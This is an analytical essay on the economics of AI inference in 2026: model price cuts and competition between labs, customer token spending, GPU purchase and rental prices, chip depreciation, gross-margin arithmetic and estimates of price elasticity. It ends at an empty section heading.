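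| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | $10 to $8 | $50 to $40 | $0.25 to $0.20 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | $10 to $8 | $50 to $40 | $1 to $0.40 |

The August price for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion that OpenAI guaranteed only until November 21. Google also launched two Gemini 4 models at introductory prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, and announced that both prices would double on December 1, according to Willison.

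OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for its latest Sol model in June and $2 in late September, a drop of 60 percent. Du's mid-tier curve predicts a drop of about 10 percent over three months. But GPT-5.6 Sol had cost the same as GPT-5.5, so the cuts followed a period without any, and three months of prices are weak evidence of the long-run rate.

Cuts to the price of cached input can matter more than cuts to the main prices. For a coding agent whose tokens are 97 percent cached input, 2 percent new input and 1 percent output, a million tokens cost $1.67 with Fable 5 and 94 cents with Fable 5.1, excluding the fee for storing the cache. The agent's bill falls by 44 percent, although Anthropic didn't change the price of new input or output. The Free Press Journal gives a similar figure of up to 45 percent for work that relies heavily on agents, and about 25 percent for typical use. Woolf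 estimates 70 to 75 percent, which is too high for this mix because cached input makes up only 58 percent of the original bill.

The price of a fixed level of ability fell even faster. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and cost 60 percent less, and Anthropic says it performs as well on most work. OpenAI estimates that Luna, after the July price cut, matched the leading models of a year earlier for about 6 percent of their price per task.

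### What customers actually paid

Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to models from many labs, and it publishes the average price its customers pay per token. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that the average rose almost 20 percent in May, stayed flat in June and fell 13.6 percent in July. Spending still grew 37 percent in July, which means customers used almost 60 percent more tokens. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) shows that the average fell another 23.2 percent in August.

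Most of that decline came from customers switching models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June, open-weight models processed 29 percent of the gateway's tokens for under 4 percent of the spending. By August, they processed 56 percent of the tokens for 14 percent of the spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

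These shares allow a rough calculation of prices, with June's average price per token set at 100. In June, a token from a closed model, whose parameters the lab keeps private, cost about 135, and one from an open-weight model cost less than 14. By August the overall average had fallen by a third, to 66, but the average for closed models had fallen only about 4 percent, to about 130.

Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found a similar decline among American firms, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models, so a shift to those models probably explains little of the decline. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, points to price cuts and to customers choosing the labs' cheaper models. The most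 advanced models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent in about a month.

When a customer switches from a lab's best model to its mid-sized one, the lab earns less but also spends less on serving them. If the customer switches instead to an open-weight model on another company's chips, the lab loses all the revenue from that customer.

### Why the labs cut prices

OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to efficiency. Under human direction, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level programs that run the model on its chips, which helped reduce serving cost by 20 percent. Its experiments also made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If the two gains are separate and both apply in full, together they reduce serving cost by about 30 percent.

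Those gains would cover Terra's 20 percent price cut but not Luna's 80 percent cut. For Luna to stay profitable on those gains alone, serving it must originally have cost less than 29 percent of its price, for a gross margin of more than 71 percent. Such a margin is possible, since it lies within the range Goedecke calculates for an older small OpenAI model once the chips are included. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, which may have lowered Luna's serving cost well before the price cut.

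Competition explains the timing better. Price cuts often come months after a launch, but OpenAI made these after three weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports. Woolf notes that at its old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of each other. In an interview for Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026), Kharazian called it a price war.

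Rival labs also charge identical prices for some models. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, at least for shorter prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, which came out eight days earlier. The labs run different models on different chips, so their serving costs are unlikely to match this closely. They probably consider each other's prices when setting their own.

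Open-weight models also push prices down because competition among the companies that serve them tends to keep their prices close to serving cost. A closed model has to be better or cheap enough to compete. In October the Chinese lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output and promised to publish its parameters within two weeks. Willison reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 53 for Fable 5.1, which was seven weeks older and cost five times as much.

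Customers can respond quickly to these differences. Woolf says they can try a new model by changing a setting in a coding tool or one piece of text in a program. Vercel found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average, and that users of open models showed no loyalty to particular labs.

A lab might also sell tokens for less than they cost to serve, hoping to keep the customers until its costs fall or it can raise the price. Some current offers are generous enough to raise that suspicion. According to Willison, subscribers who pay Anthropic or OpenAI $100, $200 or $500 a month can now get the same amount in API credits, so those who would have bought that many tokens anyway effectively get the subscription for free. But the credits cost the lab less than their face value if its API prices are above serving cost, and many will expire unused. Selling at a loss is also risky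 because customers who came for a low price can easily switch when it ends.

### Does competition push prices down to cost?

In the simplest economic model of a price war, Bertrand competition, two companies sell identical products and either could supply the whole market. Suppose each spends $1 to serve a million tokens, and one charges $4. The other can win every customer by charging $3.90, the first can answer with $3.80, and both have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $1. At that price, serving makes no profit, so neither company recovers what it spent on training.

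But if one company's serving cost is 70 cents while its rival's is still $1, the first company can charge just under $1, win all the customers and keep nearly 30 cents. It loses this profit once its rival catches up, because a saving that both companies achieve goes entirely to customers.

The price floor in this model is marginal cost, the expense of serving one more token, which can be very low for a lab with idle chips. In Goedecke's example, serving a million tokens cost about $1.04, but only 13 cents of that was for electricity and cooling. The lab has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so while some are idle, it gains from any sale above 13 cents per million tokens. A price war could therefore push prices far below the full serving cost.

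When a lab's chips are busy, it has much less reason to undercut competitors, because it couldn't serve the customers it won. OpenAI's price lists suggest that capacity is scarce at least some of the time. The company takes 30 percent off for requests that can wait two hours and 40 percent off for those that can wait eight. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it charged double for faster answers, though part of that premium reflects the higher cost of processing requests in small batches.

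The products also differ, and customers pay much more for some than for others. On Vercel's gateway in August, closed models cost almost eight times as much per token as open-weight ones but still accounted for 86 percent of spending. In early September, Anthropic's business customers on Ramp paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI's paid 48 cents. Anthropic's average had been nearly twice OpenAI's all year, although the two labs' customers may also use different mixes of large and small models.

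PitchBook attributes the premium to the cost of failed attempts. Its typical agent task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, which cost 96 cents with Fable 5.2 and 24 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol. By PitchBook's formula, three tries with Sol cost 72 cents, still less than one with Fable, even though PitchBook argues that a model at a quarter of the price isn't cheaper if it needs three tries. But someone has to notice each failure and start again. If Fable succeeds on the first try and Sol on the third, Fable is cheaper if each failed attempt costs more than 12 cents of an employee's time, which is about seven seconds at $60 an hour. PitchBook adds that a model that misreads a task is likely to misread it again, so the number of tries may be higher than the formula assumes.

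Trust and convenience probably matter too. Cheap Chinese models have been available for years, yet few of Ramp's businesses use them. Anthropic charges 10 percent more to process requests only in the United States, and OpenAI has a similar surcharge for keeping data in a particular region.

A premium for a more capable model is harder to keep. R1 undercut o1's price by 96 percent within months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5.1 on one index in seven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 soon afterwards, with better results and a lower price. A lab can stay ahead of price competition this way, but only if it keeps paying to train new models.

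### Telling an efficiency gain from a subsidy

A lab can cut its price because its costs have fallen, because it accepts a smaller profit or because it is willing to lose money. Gross margin would distinguish these cases. Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens, spends $4 to serve them and then halves its price. Its gross margin stays at 60% if its serving cost also halves, but falls to 20% if that cost stays at $4.

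| Serving cost after the cut | Gross margin | What paid for the cut |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 60%, as before | Efficiency |
| $4 | 20% | The lab's profit |
| $6, after a rise in chip rents | −20% | A subsidy |

Labs don't publish gross margins for individual models, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence, such as comparisons between closed models and open-weight ones, whose prices should follow serving cost more closely. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that the lowest price for a given benchmark score fell much more slowly among open-licence models than in the market as a whole. This suggests that shrinking margins account for part of the overall decline, but unpublished efficiency methods at closed labs could produce the same gap.

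The pattern of a price cut can also suggest its cause. OpenAI reduced Luna's prices for new input, cached input and output by exactly 80 percent each. Each uses the chips differently, so an engineering improvement would rarely make all three cheaper by the same proportion. A commercial decision more likely explains the size of the cut. Anthropic's price change for Fable 5.1 affected only cached input, as we would expect if Anthropic had found a cheaper way to store or load caches.

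According to Nolan, Anthropic raised usage limits as it cut prices with Opus 5.5, and said that efficiency savings paid for both. A lab that loses money on every token would have a reason to limit how many it sells.

Temporary prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at $2 for input and $10 for output and planned to raise the price later, but in August it made the launch price permanent. The cost of serving the model may have fallen enough to make that price profitable, or OpenAI's July price cuts may have kept Anthropic from charging more.

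## How fast is hardware getting cheaper, and how long does it keep earning?

New chips offer more computing power per dollar each year as design and manufacturing improve, but renting a chip for an hour became more expensive in 2026 because rent depends on supply and demand. An owner also has to pay for power, buildings and interest, and can't know how long a chip will keep earning revenue.

### Chip prices and performance per dollar

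Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, has hardly become cheaper to buy. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. In July 2026 sellers were listing it at $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026).

Hardware gets cheaper mainly because new chips provide more computing power per dollar. To measure this, Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, computing power per dollar grew about 49 percent a year after inflation, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the chips needed for a given amount of computing cost about a third less each year.

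Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100s. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which includes the B200 and GB300. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s. The figure for Google's TPU v6e was 5.9 times, but Epoch AI prices that chip at what Google pays its manufacturers, while the price it uses for Nvidia chips includes Nvidia's large profit.

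These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, and speeds on real workloads can differ a lot. They also cover only new chips, so a provider with a data centre full of H100s benefits only as it adds or replaces chips.

### Nvidia's claim of 15-fold cheaper tokens

Nvidia has advertised that Blackwell cuts the cost per million tokens 15-fold compared with the previous generation. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* points to a much smaller difference. Ornn, which sells data on chip rents, combined published benchmark results with the rents of September 1, 2026. The table shows the resulting costs per million output tokens for two open-weight models. The base case allows for everyday operation being less efficient than the benchmarks.

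| Model and conditions | H100 | B200 | H100 cost divided by B200 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, full use | $0.26 | $0.16 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, base case | $0.68 | $0.39 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, full use | $0.27 | $0.15 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, base case | $0.64 | $0.47 | 1.4 |

The Llama rows are the better comparison, because the gpt-oss results for the H100 come from a different testing setup.

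High rents explain part of the gap between Ornn's figures and Nvidia's. Renting a B200 cost $6.38 an hour in early September by Ornn's index, while renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October by another index. If the B200's rent was about 2.3 times the H100's and its tokens still cost 1.6 times less, it must have generated nearly four times as many tokens per hour. Much of that gain went to the chips' owners as higher rent.

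Blackwell's measured advantage over H100s also depends on the test. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72 that work almost like one large chip, which helps most when a very large model has to answer quickly. Both of Ornn's models fit on a single ordinary server, so they benefit less from the racks. SemiAnalysis says in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the racks are best for serving large models, but H100s can still be the best value for some training. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which H100s can't. Epoch AI's measure leaves this gain out because it adjusts for how many bits each number uses.

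A 15-fold reduction is therefore plausible for a particular model at a particular speed, but it is far too high as a general estimate of how much cheaper Blackwell makes inference.

### Rents fell for two years, then rose

The table shows what customers paid per hour for an H100 on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Each range covers the middle half of prices.

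| Period | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint fell from $3.05 to $1.70 by October 2025, then rose almost 40 percent to $2.35 by March 2026. From February to April, customers who wanted an H100 without a contract couldn't get one.

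Blackwell rents kept rising later in the year, with the spot rent of a B200 up 28 percent between May and November, according to data from the index company Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents for the H100 and the older A100 rose less. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) compares two indexes of B200 rents over the three months to early December. Ornn's rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour, and SemiAnalysis's from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn's December figure is more than a third higher than SemiAnalysis's, but both indexes show a clear increase.

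Part of the disagreement comes from what each index measures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that in mid-October H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Advertised prices also didn't rise for every chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

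### Why an old chip can become more expensive

Most people in the industry expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H100.

That would be true if anyone could rent a Blackwell chip. Suppose an old chip produces 10 million tokens an hour and a new one 30 million. If new chips are plentiful at $6 an hour, nobody will pay more than $2 an hour for an old one, because at that price both cost the same per token. But if the new chips are sold out, a company that can sell its tokens for 50 cents per million will pay up to $5 an hour for the old chip.

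SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI labs were renewing their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market, and some customers paid the same rate as two or three years earlier. A few renters divided up their chips and sublet them.

Expensive memory made the shortage worse. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres as a result. Epoch AI's measure doesn't include this because it ends in 2025 and covers only the chip, not the rest of the server.

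SemiAnalysis also arranges chip rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but its forecast that rents would probably keep rising was right for Blackwell chips.

### Signs of a surplus in November

In late November, however, several reports suggested that rental prices were falling. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its AI data centres, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the current market rate.

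The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Brokers told the outlet that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

These reports don't necessarily contradict the indexes. SpaceX's new price for small customers is about what large ones such as Anthropic and Google already paid, and it is still above both B200 indexes. Servers can also go unsold while rents are high, since nobody can rent a server that has no building or power connection. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) warns that chipmakers may produce chips faster than data centres can install them.

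Ornn's head of markets told Sizov's source that new American restrictions on remote access from China to advanced chips also caused a small, one-time drop in on-demand rents. The head of the neocloud General Compute estimated that the restrictions might free about a gigawatt of capacity, which he considered too little to cause a glut.

Rents rose over 2026, but contract prices suggest that customers signing longer contracts expected the shortage to ease and didn't expect a similar rise the next year. The B200's spot rent rose 28 percent, while the price of a 12-month contract rose 22 percent and that of a 24-month contract rose only 14 percent.

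Phillips (2026) concludes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that sustained profits are unlikely any time soon, because chip rents are rising while serving prices fall. These trends do reduce margins for anyone who rents chips, unless throughput rises enough to offset them.

### Power, buildings and interest

Rent normally includes power and the building, which a company that owns its chips pays for separately. The table shows the estimated hourly cost of a $40,000 chip that runs continuously for five years.

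According to SemiAnalysis, 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s, so each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The table assumes electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a building that costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. The interest rows assume a five-year loan for the chip alone, repaid in equal yearly payments.

| Expense | Cost per hour |
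|---|---|
| Price of the chip | $0.91 |
| Interest at 7 percent | $0.20 |
| Extra interest if the rate is 15 percent | $0.25 |
| Building | $0.19 |
| Electricity | $0.17 |
| Total at 15 percent | $1.72 |

The total still leaves out the server, networking, repairs and staff. Even so, electricity is a small part of it, as in Goedecke's example, and doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only about 10 percent. A delay in getting a power connection is much more serious, because the owner pays interest on the chip while it earns nothing.

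The interest rate matters more than the price of power. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that CoreWeave pays about 7 percent on 96 percent of its debt, because most of the customers behind those loans have top credit ratings. Investors now want 15 to 16 percent on its ordinary bonds, which pay for its next data centres. In the example, the higher rate raises loan payments from about $9,800 to $11,900 a year. Two companies with identical chips can therefore need very different rents to break even.

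### How quickly must a chip earn back its price?

A chip's useful life is the number of years it is worth running, which can be much shorter than the time before it breaks. Its owner will switch it off once the income from it no longer covers electricity and upkeep.

If power is scarce, the owner may replace an old chip even sooner, while it still makes money. Suppose an old chip rents for $1.50 an hour and uses 1 kilowatt, and a new one rents for $6 and uses 2 kilowatts. Replacing two old chips with one new one uses the same power and brings in an extra $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year, which could justify buying the new chip.

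The speed at which income falls determines how much a chip has to earn early on. Suppose the $40,000 chip must repay its price in five years, ignoring interest and running costs. If it keeps a fraction *r* of its income from one year to the next, its first-year income must be:

**first-year income = $40,000 / (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)**

| Year | Steady income | Income falls 30% a year | Income falls 50% a year |
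|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $14,400 | $20,600 |
| 2 | $8,000 | $10,100 | $10,300 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $7,100 | $5,200 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $4,900 | $2,600 |
| 5 | $8,000 | $3,500 | $1,300 |

To earn back its price with no idle time, the chip must rent for 91 cents an hour in the first year if income is steady, $1.65 if income falls by 30 percent a year, and $2.36 if it halves each year. If income halves each year, the owner gets back 77 percent of the price in the first two years, so a slow start or a few months without a customer would be very hard to make up later.

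The H100 did better than any of these cases required. An owner who bought one in mid-2023 and rented it out on three one-year contracts, at the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's ranges, would have charged about $2.98, $2.30 and $1.85 an hour. Income would have fallen 23 percent in the second year and 20 percent in the third. With no idle time, the owner would have earned about $62,000 in total, twice the price of the chip, before subtracting the cost of the server, power and interest. By April 2026 the going rate had risen to about $2.40.

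Blackwell owners are currently doing even better. 中财网 reports that a B200 can cover its cost in about nine months. At the two indexes' December prices, nine months of uninterrupted rental would bring in $43,000 to $59,000, so the estimate probably includes little more than the price of the chip itself. It also depends on an unusually high rent lasting.

Ornn's estimates of long-term contract prices suggest how quickly rents may fall. The rate on a five-year B200 contract is 54 percent of the one-month rate, and the rate on a three-year contract is 69 percent. These imply an average rate for the fourth and fifth years of about 31 percent of today's one-month rate, a decline of roughly 25 percent a year. The same calculation gives annual declines of about 17 percent for the H100 and 7 percent for the A100.

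These are analysts' estimates, and nobody is obliged to rent at those prices. Owners also accept lower prices on long contracts because these reduce the risk of idle chips, so the expected decline may be smaller than the estimates imply.

### Are companies writing off chips too slowly?

A company that buys a chip pays for it once but spreads the expense over the chip's expected useful life, which is called depreciation. Most companies record the same amount each year, so a $40,000 chip costs $6,667 a year over six years or $13,333 over three. Assuming a longer life makes profit look higher in the early years but doesn't change how much cash the company has.

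The table shows the lives that five large buyers gave for their servers in filings from 2025. Companies review these estimates regularly.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some | Shortened for some servers in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Lengthened from 5 years in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Lengthened from 4 years in 2022 |
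| Alphabet | 6 years | Lengthened from 4 years in 2023 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | In use since 2023 |

In the same month, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its hardware would stay useful, and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said technology was developing faster, especially in AI, and expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating profit by about $700 million. Meta expected its change to reduce depreciation by $2.9 billion.

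In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips last. He argued that five or six years is too long because Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years. By his calculation, the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and Meta's 2028 profit would be overstated by about 21 percent.

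Nvidia answered in a memo to financial analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. It said A100s from 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that all the company's A100s had customers, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. Burry replied that a chip can be in use without being profitable.

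The 2026 rental market has mostly supported the companies. A100s were about six years old, yet between March and September their utilization at the on-demand providers Ornn tracks rose from 74 to 90 percent, and their spot rent rose 20 percent. Ornn also calculates that an A100's low rent makes it cheaper than an H100 for serving gpt-oss-120b, although the results for the two chips come from different setups. Writing A100s off after three years would have been far too pessimistic.

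But the A100 and H100 aged during a shortage. Cloud companies have since bought far more Blackwell chips than they had A100s, and the Blackwells will compete with each other as well as with newer chips. If supply catches up with demand, Blackwell rents could fall much faster than A100 and H100 rents did.

Burry's criticism could also be partly right even if the chips last as long as the companies expect. If the chip whose income falls by half each year has its cost spread evenly over five years, its owner records an expense of $8,000 every year. The accounts then show a profit of $12,600 in the first year and a loss of $6,700 in the fifth, although the chip only breaks even overall. A company that buys more chips every year always has mostly young ones, and the profits on those hide the losses on the old ones until the company's growth slows.

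## Must costs fall faster than prices for inference to pay?

Inference can stay profitable even if serving prices fall faster than serving costs. A provider with a high margin can sustain this for years and make up for a thinner margin by selling more tokens. Chip time can get cheaper much more slowly than tokens do, because providers also learn to process more tokens per hour.

### The margin condition

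The gross margin on a token depends only on the ratio of cost to price:

**gross margin = 1 − serving cost / serving price**

At a price of $4 per million tokens and a cost of $1.20, the margin is 70 percent. If the price halves to $2 and the cost halves to $0.60, the margin is still 70 percent. The margin shrinks only if the price falls by a larger percentage than the cost.

A shrinking margin can stay positive for years. Suppose the serving cost starts at 30 percent of the price, and each year the price halves while the cost falls by 40 percent. The cost's share of the price then grows by a fifth each year. The margin falls from 70 percent to 48 percent after three years and reaches zero after about six and a half. At the same rates, a provider that starts with a margin of 20 percent reaches zero after about 15 months.

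Putting the earlier formula for serving cost into this one gives:

**gross margin = 1 − hardware cost / (serving price × throughput × utilisation)**

The part in brackets is the revenue from an hour of chip time. The margin holds steady as long as this revenue falls no faster than the hardware cost. A lower price reduces the revenue, but more tokens per hour increase it.

The table halves the price in the $4 example under different conditions. The last column shows how much volume has to grow to keep total gross profit unchanged.

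| Case | Serving price | Serving cost | Gross margin | Gross profit per million tokens | Volume needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | $4 | $1.20 | 70% | $2.80 | – |
| Price halves, nothing else changes | $2 | $1.20 | 40% | $0.80 | 3.5 times |
| Hardware 20% cheaper | $2 | $0.96 | 52% | $1.04 | 2.7 times |
| Hardware 20% cheaper, utilisation up from 50% to 75% | $2 | $0.64 | 68% | $1.36 | 2.1 times |
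| Hardware 20% cheaper, throughput doubles | $2 | $0.48 | 76% | $1.52 | 1.8 times |
| Hardware 30% more expensive, throughput doubles | $2 | $0.78 | 61% | $1.22 | 2.3 times |

If the price halves and throughput doubles, the margin rises from 70 to 76 percent even though the hardware cost falls by only a fifth. If chip time instead gets 30 percent more expensive, the margin falls by nine percentage points. Margins can therefore stay healthy when chip rents rise and token prices fall, as in 2026.

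Investment analysts at 22V Research (2026) think Anthropic could increase its margin in this way while its average token price falls. They expect new chips to produce far more tokens per watt, and Anthropic to use a larger share of its chips to serve customers once its training needs level off. Their forecast takes demand as given.

Utilisation can greatly change the cost of serving a token. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, cites research in which a million output tokens on identical H100s cost between $0.21 and $15.25, depending on how many requests came in. But utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so a provider whose chips are already busy has little to gain from raising it. Throughput has no such ceiling, though some ways of raising it are running out. Matsuoka argues that KV cache compression, which has been a major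 source of savings, is already close to its theoretical limit.

### How much more does a lab have to sell?

If price and cost both halve, the percentage margin stays the same but gross profit per million tokens halves. The lab then has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same gross profit.

An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic can offset falling prices if use of Claude grows faster than the price per token declines. That growth would roughly maintain revenue, but gross profit could still fall. In the case with a 52 percent margin, doubling volume restores the old revenue but leaves gross profit 26 percent lower.

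The lab also needs chips to serve the extra tokens. If throughput is unchanged, selling 2.7 times as many tokens takes 2.7 times as much chip time, which a lab may be unable to rent during a shortage. If throughput doubles, the lab needs to sell only 1.8 times as many tokens, which takes about 8 percent less chip time than before. Higher throughput therefore protects the margin and frees chips for new customers.

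Higher throughput has a drawback for the companies that own the chips, because each token then needs less of what they sell. Matsuoka calculates how fast token use has to grow to keep the industry's planned data centres busy. Announced plans would increase capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029. If the amount of data that chips must read from memory per token falls by 30 percent a year, token use has to roughly double every year for four years. It has to grow 1.6-fold a year if the annual decline is only 15 percent, and 2.4-fold if it is 45 percent.

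Recent growth has been faster than that. Google reported processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about seven times as many as a year earlier, but its count includes the AI summaries in its search results, which users don't pay for separately. Matsuoka puts growth in the public data at four- to sevenfold a year, or two- to threefold after allowing for free tokens, sales below cost and customers who moved between platforms. Future growth may be slower still, because in mid-2026 companies were starting to ration their use of AI and move some of it to their own hardware.

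Twofold growth would be enough for a lab that halves its price in a year and needs 1.8 times the volume. A lab that needs 2.7 times the volume would have to be near the top of Matsuoka's range.

### Do lower prices bring in enough demand?

Price elasticity measures how much demand responds to price. An elasticity of 1 means that halving the price doubles the volume, so revenue stays the same. If the elasticity is constant, the relationship is:

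**new volume / old volume = (old price / new price)^elasticity**

If a halved price is the only cause of growth, 2.7-fold growth requires an elasticity of about 1.4, while 1.8-fold growth requires only about 0.9. In the second case, the lab can maintain its gross profit even though its revenue falls slightly, because its costs have fallen by more.

Most estimates of how use responds to price come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every lab. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But this compares different models, and expensive models are usually better, so their quality attracts customers and hides much of the effect of price.

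Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, largely avoided this problem by comparing companies that serve the same open-weight model at different prices. They estimated a short-run elasticity of about 1.1, twice what the same data gave without accounting for differences between models. Some of this response comes from customers switching to a cheaper provider, which doesn't add to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. The researchers see little room for a Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently, here computing power, increases total consumption of it.

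*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses OpenRouter data to estimate how a model's market share depends on its price and ability. Comparing different models gave a price elasticity of about 0.7, and tracking changes in the same model's price gave about 0.9, with a wide margin of error.

They also worked backwards from profit margins. In standard pricing theory, a seller that wants the most profit chooses its margin according to how sensitive its customers are to price:

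**most profitable gross margin = 1 / elasticity**

The median gross margin in their data is 73 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. At an elasticity of 0.7, the formula has no sensible solution, because the seller could always earn more by raising its price. Zhang and colleagues think the comparison between models underestimates price sensitivity, since expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. Labs might also charge less than the most profitable price to win customers.

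| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Providers of the same open-weight model | About 1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models of similar ability | About 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same model before and after a price change | About 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sellers' profit margins | About 1.4 |

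None of these figures measures how total demand responds when every lab cuts its prices, and market-wide data can't easily measure it either. Vercel's figures for July 2026 would imply an elasticity of about 3 if the lower average price had caused all of the growth in token use. But better models and new customers increase use at any price, and much of the fall in the average price came from customers switching models.

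Demand may respond more strongly to lower prices over several years, because companies need time to find new uses for cheap tokens and build products around them. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the response to a brief price change from the response to a lasting one.

How much usage grows when prices fall probably also depends on the customer. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) assumes that independent developers are very sensitive to price, consumer services less sensitive, and business software least, since AI is central to its value. If these assumptions are right, price cuts bring in little extra use from Anthropic's most important customers. Businesses that pay by use provided about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

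Under the pricing formula, the most profitable margin stays the same as long as customers' price sensitivity does, so a lab that halves its serving cost will also halve its price. It would accept a lower margin, and let its price fall faster than its cost, only if customers became more price-sensitive, for example because a rival released a similar model. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* suggests that customers are becoming more price-sensitive and moving to cheaper models wherever they don't need the best one.

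Competition often reduces a model's sales without reducing its price. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of ability fell about 70 percent a year on OpenRouter, mainly because new models were better value. A leading model typically lost half its share of the platform's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the share it lost in its first year. The gross margin on an old model can therefore stay at 70 percent while most of its customers leave. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so a model probably loses large companies more slowly.

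### When prices fall faster than efficiency improves

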